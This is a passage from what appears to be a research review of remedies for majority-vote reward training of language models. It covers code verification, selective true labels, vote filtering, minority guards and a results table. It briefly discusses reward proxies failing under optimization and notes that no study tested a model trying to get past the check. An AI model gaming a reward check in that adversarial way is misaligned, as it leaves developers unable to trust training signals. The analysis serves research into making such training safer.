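where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. They link $\alpha$ to regressional failure, which lowers it, and $\beta$ mostly to extremal failure, which raises it. If developers collect new human judgments and retrain the reward model in $k$ equal stages, the formula predicts a gain of $\beta d \log k$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, quality is 3.1 after one stage and 7.3 after four. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.8 costs 2 points in both cases, so retraining makes up for the extremal loss and does nothing about the regressional one. This is a prediction that assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage, and they didn't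 test it.

The best defense of the taxonomy is therefore that the four types call for different remedies, even where their boundaries are unclear.

### Checking answers with outside tools

Most of the remedies researchers tested in 2026 are meant to make majority votes safer to train on. They differ in how much information they use from outside the model.

Running code is one source of such information. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each solution into a short program, ran the program, and checked whether its output matched the solution's answer. Solutions that passed got extra votes. Suppose five solutions give 12 and three give 15, and only two of the solutions giving 15 pass. If each verified solution counts as five votes, 15 wins by 11 votes to 5. For five small models, average accuracy on three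 mathematics tests was 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than with ordinary voting. The relative gains tended to be larger on harder problems.

A code check can correct an arithmetic error that the samples share, which drawing more samples cannot do. But the program comes from the solution it checks, so if the solution rests on a misreading of the problem, the program can repeat it. Once the reward depends on passing the code check, the check also becomes part of the proxy, and the developer has to watch it for the same four failures.

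A stronger model can provide solutions to train on as well as judge them. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a larger model's solutions, keeping only those with correct answers, and its accuracy on 60 competition problems rose by 13 to 16 points in three runs. Fine-tuning on its own solutions changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points when they were filtered by majority vote, and by +1.8 points in a single run when they were filtered by true answers. Filtering by true answers added little here because it could only select from solutions the model already wrote. The runs were short, though, with three rounds of 256 problems each.

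### Spending a small budget of true labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with true answers for a fifth of the questions and majority votes for the rest. When they chose those questions at random, the models did about as well as with no true answers, so it matters which questions get true answers.

Their method looks for questions where the vote would mislead training the most. It scores a set of samples against the vote and against the true answer, standardizes both lists of rewards, and measures the distance between them. Suppose five of eight samples share a wrong answer. The distance is 2.8 if none of the other three is correct, 4.9 if one is, and 5.7 if all three are. A wrong vote therefore does the most damage when it suppresses correct answers that the model was already giving.

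Calculating this distance requires the true answer, so the researchers used the labels they had already bought to train two small classifiers that predict the distance from the samples. The method kept the votes that looked reliable, paid for labels where the predicted distance was large, and discarded the remaining questions. Two of the three models scored within about a point of their results from training on true answers alone, and the third within about four points.

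Discarding doubtful votes seems to have mattered as much as choosing the right questions to label. A version that chose questions by the actual distance, but trained on votes for all the others, did worse on every model. For several selection methods, training on only the labeled fifth of the questions worked better than also training on votes for the rest.

The researchers attribute collapse to wrong votes because hiding those votes kept training stable. That seems to conflict with what He and colleagues found, which was no collapse after training on a few dozen problems with almost entirely wrong votes. The two results may be compatible because nearly all of a model's votes become wrong as it drifts toward one fixed answer, so hiding wrong votes also removes the feedback that drives the drift.

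### Filtering votes and guarding minorities

A developer with no labels can still ignore votes that look uncertain. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a rule that rewards the leading answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. Rewarding an answer with a small share is especially risky because common training methods standardize rewards within each question. If a fraction $f$ of the samples gives the rewarded answer, each of those samples gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This weight is 2 when $f$ is 20% and 0.5 when $f$ is 80%, so each rewarded sample has more influence on training when the vote is less certain.

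*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined current votes with past ones while training models to judge which of two replies is better. If the current votes average −0.2 and the past labels average +0.5, the label is positive. If the two cancel exactly, the question gets no label. Exact cancellation must be uncommon, so the method probably works mainly by letting old votes outweigh new ones. Combining the votes added 0.8 and 0.5 points over ordinary voting. Adding a reward for similar written explanations brought the total gains to 1.5 and 1.8 points.

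Wang, Wang and colleagues kept the uncertain votes but made training more cautious on questions where the samples were split. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. They targeted sampling noise because a confident wrong majority looks exactly like a confident right one.

Filtering by votes removes many bad labels, but any vote filter still lets through errors the model makes consistently. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), answers with at least half of the votes were right 87% of the time over 29,434 problems, but only 69% on a harder subset chosen for its lower agreement.

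Some methods try to select the correct answer even when only a minority of samples give it. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) also uses the similarity of the samples' reasoning and the model's confidence. This helps if correct solutions resemble each other more than wrong ones do, but a shared misconception could make the wrong ones more alike. *Dual Consensus* (2026) makes a second version of the model unlearn the dominant answer, then scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its probabilities in the two versions. Suppose a wrong answer falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the right one rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The wrong answer scores 0.17 and the right one 0.34, so the method selects the right one. If the answer that started at 0.5 was right, the same calculation selects a wrong one. The paper's proof assumes that unlearning suppresses the wrong answer and preserves the true one, but the developer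 doesn't know in advance whether the dominant answer is wrong.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that when two models answered 500 mathematics problems with nine samples per problem, the correct answer appeared at least once but was outvoted on 6.6% of the problems. Better voting could correct at most those cases and the few ties, because it can't help when the correct answer never appears.

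Lin and colleagues' guard acts during training, while correct answers are disappearing from the vote. In one model, the correct answer made up 41.1% of the samples while the majorities were still changing and only 3.3% after they had settled. The guard gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes, right or wrong, so it delays the loss of correct answers without identifying which answers are correct. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. It works best on problems that the model initially gets right 30–70% of the time.

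### Comparing the results

The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary majority-vote training.

| Remedy | Models | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code checks (Liao and colleagues) | Five, with 1 to 4 billion parameters | +1.5 to +2.9 |
| True labels for a random fifth (Wang, Lu and colleagues) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | −0.3, +0.1, −1.1 |
| True labels for a chosen fifth, doubtful votes discarded (Wang, Lu and colleagues) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | +2.5, +5.0, +7.1 |
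| Combining past and current votes (Liang and colleagues) | Qwen3 4B and 8B | +0.8, +0.5 |
| Guard for vanishing answers (Lin and colleagues) | Llama 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B | +5.1, +3.2, +2.1 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the remedies, because the tests and training conditions differ. Even ordinary majority-vote training gave different results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same 500 problems, reaching 52.1% in Lin and colleagues' comparison and 61.6% in Liao and colleagues'. The guard raised the lower figure to 57.3%, still below Liao and colleagues' result without any remedy. A competing method also averaged slightly higher than the guard on that model, at 29.6% versus 29.2%.

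The kind of error a remedy addresses is a better basis for choosing it. Filters and more cautious updates deal with sampling noise. Guards and stored labels slow the feedback that leads to collapse. For errors that a model makes confidently every time, only code checks, true labels and stronger teachers add evidence that the model's votes lack. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards in general are more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation when they depend less on independent evidence. None of these experiments tested a model that was trying to get past the check, so they provide no evidence about adversarial failure.

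A developer with only a few hundred labels should probably use them to measure accuracy before using any for training. Labeling a fifth of a training set the size of DAPO would require about 3,500 labels, while Shafayat and colleagues used about 174 to find a good stopping point.
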